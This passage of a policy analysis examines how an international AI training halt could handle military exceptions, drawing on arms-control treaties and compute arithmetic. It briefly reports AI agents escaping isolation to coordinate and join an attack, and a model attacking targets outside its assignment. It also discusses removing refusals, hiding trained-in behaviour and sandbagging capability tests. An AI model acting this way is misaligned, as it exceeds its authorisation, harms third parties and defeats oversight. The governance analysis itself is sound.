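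In 2022 the members reopened the subject and set up a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025 and made the next review conference the final deadline. Paxton and Yassif (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, called this an important political opportunity and listed many ways to collect data, analyse it and house the work in an institution. They wrote that the 50-year-old convention's lack of monitoring still made it very difficult to tell legitimate work from illegitimate.

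### The chemical convention's numbers

The chemical convention also begins with a test of purpose. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The purposes permitted by Article II(9) are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's authority for the convention, explains that the condition on types and quantities protects against abuse of the intent test.

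The convention sets stricter limits on the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, which it lists in Schedule 1. For research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, each state may have no more than one tonne of these agents in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. The table shows where a state may make them, according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

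| Where a state may make Schedule 1 agents | Purpose | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The state's one-tonne total; 100 litres per reaction vessel and 500 litres altogether, ignoring vessels of 5 litres or less | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
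| Small laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, but not protective | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The limits on vessels are useful because an inspector can measure a 100-litre vessel without judging what the host intends to do with it. The vessels must also sit in production lines that cannot run continuously, so a state would have to rebuild the plant to produce in bulk, and inspectors might notice.

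A state must give the inspectorate a detailed technical description of a new facility at least 180 days before work starts. Each year it reports what it made, used and stored, and what it expects to make the following year. Inspectors visit, and may also leave monitoring instruments on site. At the single small-scale facility, they mainly check the quantities and the one-tonne limit. At the protective facility, they must also judge whether the amounts are consistent with the declared purpose, but this judgement covers only 10 kilograms at a known address.

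The rules are strictest for defence. A university may make 90 grams of a Schedule 1 agent a year for medical research without declaring it, but an army that makes any amount for protection must do so at a declared site. Defence laboratories have accepted this, and Britain's at Porton Down, for example, receives the inspectors.

Fixed numbers in a treaty sometimes need adjusting. States must give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 agent to another member. This was awkward for medical laboratories that need tiny samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for diagnosis. In 1999 the members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less.

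### How the chemical limits have held up

Members of the chemical convention declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks by July 2023, and inspectors verified the destruction. There is no well-known case of a state diverting agents from a declared small-scale facility to make weapons, and the proven violations took place outside the declared system.

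In March 2018 a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed in secret, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. It killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, that summer. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. Less than six months before the attack, the inspectorate had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The inspectors could have been right about those weapons and still have missed a small undeclared supply, which is enough for an assassination.

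Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 in 2018, so states did not have to count them towards the one-tonne limit. Using them as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention's general definition covers any toxic chemical. In 2019 the members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, including Novichoks, in the first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the inspectorate found that his samples contained a related agent not covered by the extended list.

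Chlorine cannot go on such a list with a one-tonne limit, because water companies and factories use enormous quantities of it. Investigators from the inspectorate found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018. That chlorine counted as a chemical weapon only under the test of purpose.

The exception for law enforcement has caused the longest argument. Police may use tear gas, which the convention forbids soldiers to use as a method of warfare. Article II(9) permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" suggests that police may do more than control riots. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful anaesthetics, and more than 120 hostages died. Some states thought the convention allowed police to use such chemicals, while others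 feared that armies could develop new weapons and claim they were for policing.

The convention's numerical limits did not help resolve this dispute. States must declare which agents they hold for riot control, but the convention does not limit the amount, and that duty does not clearly cover anaesthetics. In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the members decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such drugs as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against. The chemical convention has therefore worked better where it specifies quantities and sites than where it relies on broad wording.

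### How far the lesson applies to AI

The chemical convention has inspectors as well as numerical limits, and nobody can tell how well either would have worked alone. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up, because the largest military powers had nuclear weapons and expected little benefit from gas. For both reasons, comparing the two treaties doesn't settle whether numerical limits work better than limits based on purpose.

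Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) also defend purpose tests in *The INTENT Framework*, concluding that the biological convention's broad definition is resilient and can adapt to future technology. They have a point, because a list of agents drawn up in 1972 would have missed those that genetic engineering later made possible. The Novichok and chlorine cases also support their view. Drafters who set a numerical limit would do well to keep a general test of purpose as a backup.

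Even in biology, a facility's size and location can help reveal a weapons program, and they are easier to observe than motives. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service published a list of signs of a weapons program, which included fermenters larger than 50 litres or with a total capacity above 200 litres. An American military list from the same year compared 40 features of weapons plants and legitimate ones. Both governments therefore knew roughly what inspectors should look for, but the biological weapons treaty gave nobody the right to inspect.

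For AI, the number of chips corresponds to the vessel, and the data centre that holds them corresponds to the address. Inspectors can count chips and might be able to limit how much training is done on them, but verifying that a model is defensive would be as hard as it was for a vaccine plant. This is a reason to set a numerical limit on any exception that states make for defensive training.

A limit on quantity works for nerve agents because an army needs a lot of them, since battlefield use consumes the agent and most of it never reaches anyone. The United States once declared almost 28,000 tonnes. One tonne is enough to test masks but far too little to fight a war. Using a trained model doesn't consume it, so a ministry that completed one permitted training run could copy the weights to every base it has, limited only by the chips available for inference.

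Germs are a closer comparison. Bacteria multiply, so a gram can become a tonne after about 20 doublings, given enough nutrients and equipment. A rule that allowed each state a few grams of anthrax would do little to prevent a large program unless it also limited the fermenters. Similarly, a halt that allowed each state one defensive model would have to control the chips that could run it, but the training halts described so far do not restrict inference.

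The permitted amount might also be dangerous in itself. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a model that can design its own successor. If a state could train one within its defensive allowance, the limit would fail even if everyone obeyed it. Better training methods would also let states train more capable models each year with the same allowance of computation, whereas a tonne of sarin is no deadlier now than it was in 1997.

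It would also be harder to prove that a model had been destroyed. Inspectors can watch an incinerator destroy nerve agent and compare the weight destroyed with the declared stock, but they could not rule out a hidden copy of a deleted model.

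## Could armed forces keep using existing and narrow AI models?

Drafters could try to win over defence ministries with a compromise. Nobody, including armed forces, could train a new frontier model, but armed forces could keep running their existing general models and building narrow ones. This is one kind of halt with permitted state uses, and the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to it.

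A defense ministry would like the compromise because everything it relies on would still work on the first day of a halt. Its chatbots would still answer questions, and its engineers could still improve the software that guides drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The army could keep doing so with its existing models.

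The drawbacks for armed forces would grow with time. The Pentagon's January strategy, quoted by Singh, calls for replacing components "at commercial velocity", but no newer general model would arrive under a halt. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's opposition to a slowdown extends to military AI. The Pentagon would therefore probably prefer no halt to the compromise, and the compromise to a comprehensive halt.

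A narrow model may be the better tool for some jobs. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Justin Lynch, a defence analyst, told the reporters that someone had apparently used a chatbot that wasn't designed for targeting. The article also quotes Tyler Saltsman, whose company sells small military models, in favour of using them.

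Inference is easier to permit than training because it creates no new model, and governments can test existing models before they sign. Scher and colleagues also see continued use as a reward for joining, since members can keep running their chips as long as inspectors can check them. But a member could switch those chips to training overnight. This shortens its breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. A state with neither chips nor chip factories might need a decade or more.

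### What 10^23 FLOP of post-training allows

The draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. The formula used earlier for training computation gives the amount of text a ministry could train on within that cap:

tokens = 10^23 ÷ (6 × number of weights)

For a model with a trillion weights, the allowance covers about 17 billion tokens, or 25 million pages of 500 words. For one with 70 billion weights, it covers about 240 billion tokens, or 360 million pages. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they could train on more text within the same allowance. A ministry could therefore teach an existing model its abbreviations, equipment, report formats and much of its classified archive. It could also train away the model's refusals, which takes far less computation.

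Teaching the model to reason much better would be harder. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 10^24 FLOP more to train than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. That difference is ten times the cap, though the estimates are rounded, so the true ratio could be well above or below ten. DeepSeek's methods also date from early 2025, and a ministry with better ones might get a similar improvement with less compute.

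The cap also needs firmer counting rules. In reinforcement learning, a ministry might generate a hundred attempts at a task and train only on the best. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, so the other 99 attempts should probably count toward the cap. But if the ministry had generated the attempts months earlier as ordinary inference, its lawyers could argue they were not part of the run.

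The draft also sets its limits per run. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no review or approval, and the ministry could still use one to train the trillion-weight model on about 2.5 million pages. Twelve such runs would together exceed the 10^23 cap without anyone outside the ministry reviewing the data. The counting rule suggested earlier for runs divided among states would prevent this too, if drafters applied it to post-training.

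### When does a model stop being narrow?

Scher and colleagues would allow research on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Their examples include medical diagnosis, industrial automation and robots for particular tasks, but none involves weapons. An army could argue, often correctly, that a system for recognising tanks is as specific as one for recognising tumours.

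Size is a poor guide to whether a model is narrow. Suppose the ministry's radar model has 300 million weights and is trained on 10 million images, going through the full set 100 times and dividing each image into 1,000 patches. If each patch counts as a token, training takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the level that needs approval. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft's limit for new models, to train ESM3, a protein model that can't write a report or plan an attack. A small language model can do many different things, although it does most of them badly.

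It is more useful to ask what a model accepts, what it produces, and what it can do outside its declared task.

| Use | Narrow | Doubtful | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Marks vehicles in radar images | Combines images and intercepted messages to rank targets | Reads orders and reports, then recommends whom to strike |
| Navigation | Works out a drone's position from the terrain below | Learns evasive tactics in a simulator for many kinds of vehicle | Carries out spoken orders such as following a convoy but avoiding villages |
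| Cyber | Flags unusual network traffic | Looks for one type of flaw in program code | Plans an intrusion and writes the code for it |

A narrow model can mark a truck in an image, but deciding whether the truck matters as a target takes a general model, because it involves reading messages, weighing evidence and knowing something about the enemy's plans. Navigation can rely on narrow models for longer, since flying even a complicated route doesn't require language. It will need a more general model once commanders want to give orders in ordinary speech.

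Cyber models are the hardest to keep narrow. To break into an unfamiliar network, a model must read documentation, write programs, run them and work out why they failed. AI research requires the same skills. If a halt permitted a "narrow" model for cyber operations, a defence ministry could end up with a model capable of AI research, whether or not it intended to.

A treaty could use a rule such as this:

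A narrow model accepts only the inputs and produces only the outputs listed in its declaration. Its developer may not build it from the weights of a general model, and the model must fail tests of general language, programming and planning.

Some honest projects would fail this test, because developers often save time by starting from a general model that already recognises objects or speech. A developer who runs the tests could also cheat easily by training the model to give bad answers. An inspector would want to see the training data as well, which for a targeting model means the army's own sensor recordings.

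Even narrow models can be combined into a broader system. A ministry could connect its radar model, a route planner and a malware detector to a language model it already owned. The language model would process an order, select which of the others to use and combine their results. Every part would comply with the treaty, but the combined system could do things that no part could do before the halt.

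### How a model gains ability without training

Connecting a model to tools is one of several ways to make it more capable without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes giving the model worked examples and useful documents, telling it to reason step by step, and building software (called scaffolding) that splits a task into smaller goals and hands them to copies of the model.

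Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated these gains by working out how much more training computation would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to using more than five times as much training computation, and some to more than twenty times as much. Scher and colleagues cite a figure that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain is worth about a year and a half of algorithmic progress.

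An army couldn't count on repeating those gains. Some of the techniques involved fine-tuning, and the benefits varied from task to task. Today's commercial models also already include many of the methods from 2023, so part of the improvement has been made. Still, nobody knows how much more is possible, and a ten-year halt would give engineers a long time to look for it.

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts work best where someone can check the result. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 87 per cent for a hundred attempts. Repeated attempts suit cyber operations, because operators can check whether an attack program breaks into a test machine. They help an intelligence analyst much less, because the analyst can't check which of a hundred forecasts of an enemy's next move is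 correct.

The number of copies the ministry could run depends on how many chips it has. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a trillion-weight model needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Suppose the ministry's 10,000 H100-equivalents run at only 10 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, since inference often uses chips inefficiently. They could generate about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. No ministry has 20,000 analysts who can read every language and work around the clock, though the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

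Large groups of copies can also behave in ways nobody planned. The testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a cyber evaluation that July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is unclear about whether this sort of development would be allowed. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights, but its commentary lists better inference algorithms among the research that states should prohibit. A contractor writing new scaffolding for an army could argue that the work was legal. Outsiders would be unlikely to see the result, since it would be ordinary software on a classified network.

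### Are existing models safe to leave in use?

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. The compromise depends on that judgement. They also said that a halt would have to control inference as well as training if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development.

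The evidence on catastrophic harm has changed since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

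A halt that began after Astra's release would leave Astra in use. An army would want the model without its refusals, and could probably remove them within the post-training cap if it had the weights. So the compromise would allow the use that looks most dangerous on current evidence.

The evidence on AI research is more mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (July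 2026), Claude agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These reports make the 2025 judgement hard to rely on, though they don't show that a model from 2026 could design its successor without people. Even if the model weren't brilliant, a ministry with 20,000 copies could have them try thousands of small changes to training methods, test each one in a run too small to need approval, and pass the promising ones to human researchers. This research would break the draft's rules, but most of it would look like permitted inference on an inspector's instruments.

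Scher and colleagues expected this problem to get worse the longer a halt is delayed. They thought it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether someone is using an existing one for dangerous work. AI companies already monitor what their customers ask for, but no army would let a company or a foreign inspector read its questions. If models are more capable when a halt begins, the treaty will depend more on monitoring how they are used, which is the kind of check armies are least likely to accept.

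Drafters could respond by deciding which existing models stay in service. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battle fleets of five powers, named the ships to be scrapped. A halt could likewise list each permitted model, with a hash of its weights, and leave out any that reached an agreed level in cyber or research tests. This would require a new testing power, because the draft lets the technical body demand tests only of models that developers make or modify under its rules. The body could not demand tests of a model made before the halt and not trained further.

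The list would also need a cut-off date before the signing. Otherwise each side would have a reason to rush to finish its largest training run during the negotiations.

Limits on chips would help limit how many copies of a model armed forces could run. Under the draft, the technical body may restrict how fast chips run, and the council may cap yearly chip production at a level that lets states replace old chips and expand modestly. Armies would resist both limits because they would want more copies in wartime.

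### Who gains from a freeze?

A freeze favours whoever has the better models when it starts. A country seven months behind would reach today's best level in about seven months if training continued, but it could not lawfully train models that good during a ten-year halt. The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed in recent years, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, so a freeze would disadvantage China less than it once would have.

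The freeze would also make chips more valuable, because the side with more of them could run more copies of the existing models. Americans have bought about seven times as much AI computing power as the Chinese since 2022. According to an analysis in an Anthropic paper, reported by The Decoder, Huawei's total computing capacity will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it wants tighter export controls. If the forecast is roughly right, freezing models without limiting chips would let the American advantage grow.

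Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and could lose some of it. Thieves might copy the weights, or a weaker developer could use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly from R1, to improve smaller models. At 10,000 tokens per sample, training a 32-billion-weight model on them once takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which the draft would allow without approval. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and Beijing calls it common practice, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026).

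ABC Color reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to choke China's AI development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) attributes a similar plan to unnamed American policymakers, who he says want to stretch their lead to as much as two years before making a deal. A freeze with the Americans two years ahead would be far worse for China than one with them seven months ahead.

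Mahmood also argues that strategic arms agreements between two countries have worked only when the sides were equal or when the weaker side concluded that it could not win. A weaker power can accept an unequal limit for a while, as Japan did under the Washington Naval Treaty, which involved more than two countries. Japan agreed to a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, resented the limit, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

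Letting China stop later could offset the American lead that a halt would freeze in place. For example, the United States would stop training in January, and China could continue until its best model matched the American one on agreed tests, or until August at the latest. This plan is simple to explain and doesn't require either country to share secrets. But a Chinese developer could keep training longer by hiding its model's real ability. The world would also end up with two sets of dangerous models instead of one, and an American president would have to defend stopping first.

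Sharing models would avoid the extra training. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but their draft gives no state access to another's model without the owner's consent. American companies could serve Chinese hospitals and factories from their own data centres. That would not improve the military balance, because China's army would not trust an American server with its war plans.

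To even out the military balance, the leading country would have to share its model weights, and it is hard to imagine Washington giving Beijing a model that can break into well-defended networks. Washington might promise to share older weights after several years, once software makers had fixed the flaws those models could find. China's army would still have reason to hesitate to use them, because developers can train hidden behaviour into a model and nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

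## Could states be allowed a limited amount of defensive training?

Existing models would become outdated during a halt, and defence ministries would soon ask to train new ones. They would probably cite network defence, testing what dangerous models can do, AI safety research, or a joint international project. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no exception for defence, so drafters would have to write one.

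Much of this work doesn't need large-scale training. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power grid, testers can train away an existing model's refusals. A lot of safety research also uses existing or small models. New training matters when researchers want to know how a more capable model would behave. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, training stronger models would let researchers study those problems but would also risk such a failure.

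Some developers hope that AI systems will do the safety research themselves. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still does. A state might ask for permission to train such a system, but Scher and colleagues doubt the plan would work. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and their operators might not be able to control better ones. A system that could do original safety research would also have most of the skills needed to design its successor.

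### Finding flaws to repair or exploit

Suppose the ministry trains a model to protect its networks. The model reads a program's code and looks for a place where unexpected input could make the program misbehave. It must then write such an input and try it to find out whether the flaw is real. A defender would then rewrite the faulty lines. An attacker would do most of the same work, but would finish by developing the test input into a way of controlling the machine. An inspector who read all the training data would learn that the model was good at finding flaws, but not what the ministry planned to do with them.

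Governments have kept such flaws for their own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's attack code. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that code and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

A treaty could regulate what the ministry does with the software flaws it finds, rather than certify the model. The ministry might have to report every flaw to the software's maker within a week. Inspectors could later run the model on randomly chosen programs and compare its findings with the ministry's reports. If the ministry had held back a tenth of the flaws, a random sample of 30 flaws would include at least one unreported flaw 96 per cent of the time. But a model rarely finds exactly the same flaws twice, so the ministry could blame a mismatch on chance. The inspectors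 would also learn about flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

### Attackers outside the halt

Defenders may need models as strong as those of an attacker who ignores the halt, whether that is a state that never joined or a member that cheats. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think people may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems, but they expect a period before then when AI can attack those systems. If an outsider trained a stronger model in that period, members with frozen models could face attacks that their own tools had missed. Scher and colleagues would respond by trying to stop the outsider, which might not work.

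Defenders do have some advantages. They have their own software's source code and can search it for flaws before release, and they could run many copies of existing models on declared chips. Their worst problem is often getting fixes installed. A hospital or waterworks can take months to update its machines, and a stronger model would do little to speed that up.

A quota based on matching the attacker also has no natural limit. About 11,600 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a cautious ministry would ask for at least that much. A rival could not tell whether the resulting model was defensive, and would ask for as much or more. Drafters could bar states from using the quota until the treaty body found evidence that someone outside the halt had passed the limit. But defenders would then start late, and the evidence might come from spies who did not want to share it.

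### Testing one design

Suppose each state were allowed to use 10^25 FLOP a year for defensive training, ten times the halt's limit for a new model. It could train only in one declared facility, with foreign inspectors present. The model could run only there, and the state and the treaty body would jointly control its weights.

The yearly quota stops a state from using "defence" as cover for unlimited training, but it needs a hardware limit to go with it. The ministry's 10,000 H100-equivalents could use up the quota of 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days and, if nobody intervened, do 30 times as much training in the rest of the year. About 320 H100-equivalents would take the whole year to reach the quota, and inspectors could enforce that cap by counting chips. However, the ministry would then wait a year for its model, or longer if it also used the chips to search for flaws.

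If the ministry used a yearly quota of 10^25 FLOP to keep training the same model for ten years, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP, so the treaty would also need a lifetime limit for each model. Better training methods are harder to control. If training became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the quota would have to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a little over two years to hold capability steady. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

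**The single facility** gives inspectors one site to monitor and makes any large training run elsewhere a violation, whatever its purpose. But a state could still build a second site in secret, and a copy with 320 chips would be too small to detect from satellite images or power records. Engineers at the declared facility would also gain skills and improve methods that the state could later use on a larger hidden cluster.

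Foreign inspectors can count the chips and check that nobody swaps the declared run for another, but they cannot certify the run's purpose. If they see the model's findings, they may learn how to break into the host's networks. Inspectors from a neutral country would reduce that risk, though they could still sell secrets.

**The ban on running the model elsewhere** stops the army from copying it to every base. But a defensive model is useless unless some of its output leaves the facility. Suppose the facility may send out 10 megabytes a day. At that rate, the weights of a trillion-weight model, at two bytes each, would take almost 550 years to leave. The 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to improve smaller models would take about nine years, at 10,000 tokens per sample and four bytes per token. But an attack program may need only a few kilobytes, so it could leave on the first day. Even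 a legitimate software fix can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the flaw, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

**Joint control of the weights** works by encrypting them and splitting the key between the host and the treaty body. Neither part of the key reveals anything by itself, so someone who stole the encrypted weights could not run the model without both parts. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and the host has physical control of the chips. The host could try to read their memory, or expel the inspectors while the model was running.

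Joint control also lets the treaty body block use of the model by withholding its part of the key. An American ministry under cyberattack from China would not want to depend on a body in which China had a veto. But an emergency override would let the ministry use the model alone whenever it declared an emergency.

The design suits safety research better than cyber defence. Safety researchers can publish their findings without removing the model from the facility, but network defenders need a steady flow of results that an attacker would also want, and they may need them within hours. The cap of 320 chips helps in both cases, because a state that seized its own facility would still need ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP with the chips inside.

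### Paragraph 14 and naval reactors

The nuclear inspection system shows the risk of exceptions with vague terms. States that have renounced nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid them to use uranium in a submarine's reactor. Because inspectors cannot follow the submarine to sea, paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) model inspection agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban.

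The state must tell the agency what it is doing and promise not to make nuclear weapons from the material. The two then agree on an arrangement that suspends inspections while the material is in military use. The state reports the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

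The drafters chose this weakness. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) reports that the agency's director general first proposed requiring each arrangement to have the approval of its Board of Governors, where member governments sit. Negotiators objected that the treaty allowed such uses, so no government should be able to block one because it disliked the purpose. They also wanted arrangements to go through quickly.

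Paragraph 14 had gone untested for half a century when Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021, a pact under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls the paragraph a loophole and warns that inspectors would lose their continuous record of the nuclear material, and that a state could divert some of it. The risk is greater with weapon-grade fuel, which a state could use in a bomb without enriching it further.

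Australia was still negotiating with the agency in mid-2026. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), they met again in March to discuss how to inspect the program's new facilities and how to define the area within which inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors had already visited sites and taken environmental samples. Australia promised that the agency would be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material at any stage of a submarine's life, but its statement did not explain how inspectors would do this while the submarine was at sea.

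Brazil is building its own submarine and has a separate agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspectorate. Article 13 of that agreement serves the same purpose as paragraph 14. Brazil (2022) reported sending the IAEA a first proposal for special procedures that May. The IAEA (2024) reported that it received preliminary information about the planned facilities a year later, and that the parties then held four more meetings. Brazil (2026) told a conference in May that consultations had continued regularly, that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium, and that there should be "no one-size-fits-all approach". It also rejected making the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, a condition of its treaty rights.

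By November 2026 no country had concluded an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. In September, South Korea had joined the countries seeking one, and it expected technical talks to last throughout 2027.

Governments also still disagree about who decides how inspectors monitor submarine fuel. China wants the IAEA's board and all its member states to settle the arrangements for South Korea, while Washington says the agency has the authority to negotiate by itself, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Britain, speaking for the AUKUS partners, denied that anyone would bypass the board. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), it promised to bring Australia's finished arrangement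 to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

None of the three countries has used the paragraph to divert uranium, and all three have chosen to negotiate in some detail. Outside pressure helps. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the agency went badly. A supplier of AI chips could put similar pressure on a small state that wanted a defensive quota. It could not put that pressure on the United States, and it could put less on China each year as China makes more of its own chips.

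A clause copied from paragraph 14 would do more damage in a training halt than in nuclear safeguards. The ministry could withdraw its 10,000 chips for a two-year "defensive" project and perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP without inspection. Inspectors can weigh and analyse uranium that comes back from a submarine, but returned chips carry no reliable record of what they trained. Drafters would have to settle the inspection terms before the halt began and require inspections to continue during the permitted activity.

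### One shared project instead of national quotas

If 20 states each had a quota of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch 20 facilities, and the states could train 20 new models a year. A single international project could instead train one model for all 20 states. Any other large training run would then be illegal, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a national project was really defensive.

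Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis made a proposal of this kind in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level.) Miotti's draft treaty from the same year gives a similar role to an international agency, which would study very powerful AI systems and learn to control them. The agency could lift the cap on training if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. It would then be judging its own work, so a separate body should probably make that decision.

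Scher and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They suggest that a globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for ending the halt, after years of successful safety research. A project that started earlier could produce the system the halt was supposed to prevent, and international ownership would not make that system easier to control.

Other proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some aim to give researchers more computing power and would not restrict anyone else. CERN is a good model for sharing the cost of expensive machines, but under its founding convention it cannot do work for military requirements and must make its results generally available. Safety researchers could work under those rules, but a team with a list of unrepaired flaws in the world's banking software could not, because it would have to keep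 the list secret.

A shared project would also concentrate the risk of theft. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home, and they helped Pakistan build a bomb. Staff at a shared AI project would learn training methods that their governments could use later, and a single stolen file could contain the best model in the world. The host country could also seize the site. Splitting the key to the weights among several governments would make seizure less useful, but if every part of the key was needed, any one government could stop the work.

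For cyber defence, the project could search for flaws in the software that nearly everyone uses and send fixes to all members at the same time. No ministry would give the code of its weapons or intelligence systems to a laboratory that employed a rival's citizens, so each ministry would have to search that code with the models it already had.

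## Which version of a halt would rivals believe?

A government that stops its own training needs to believe that its rivals have stopped too. That belief depends on whether the rivals have a reason to obey and on what evidence would appear if they didn't. Two small models help compare the versions of a halt. Their numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

### When cheating pays

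Suppose a state gains G if it trains in secret and nobody finds out, and suffers a penalty S if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − p) × G − p × S

Obeying is worth zero on this scale, so the state obeys when cheating is worth less than zero, which means:

p > G ÷ (G + S)

If the state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, it obeys when the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. Inspectors could therefore deter it from cheating even if they would miss almost three violations in four.

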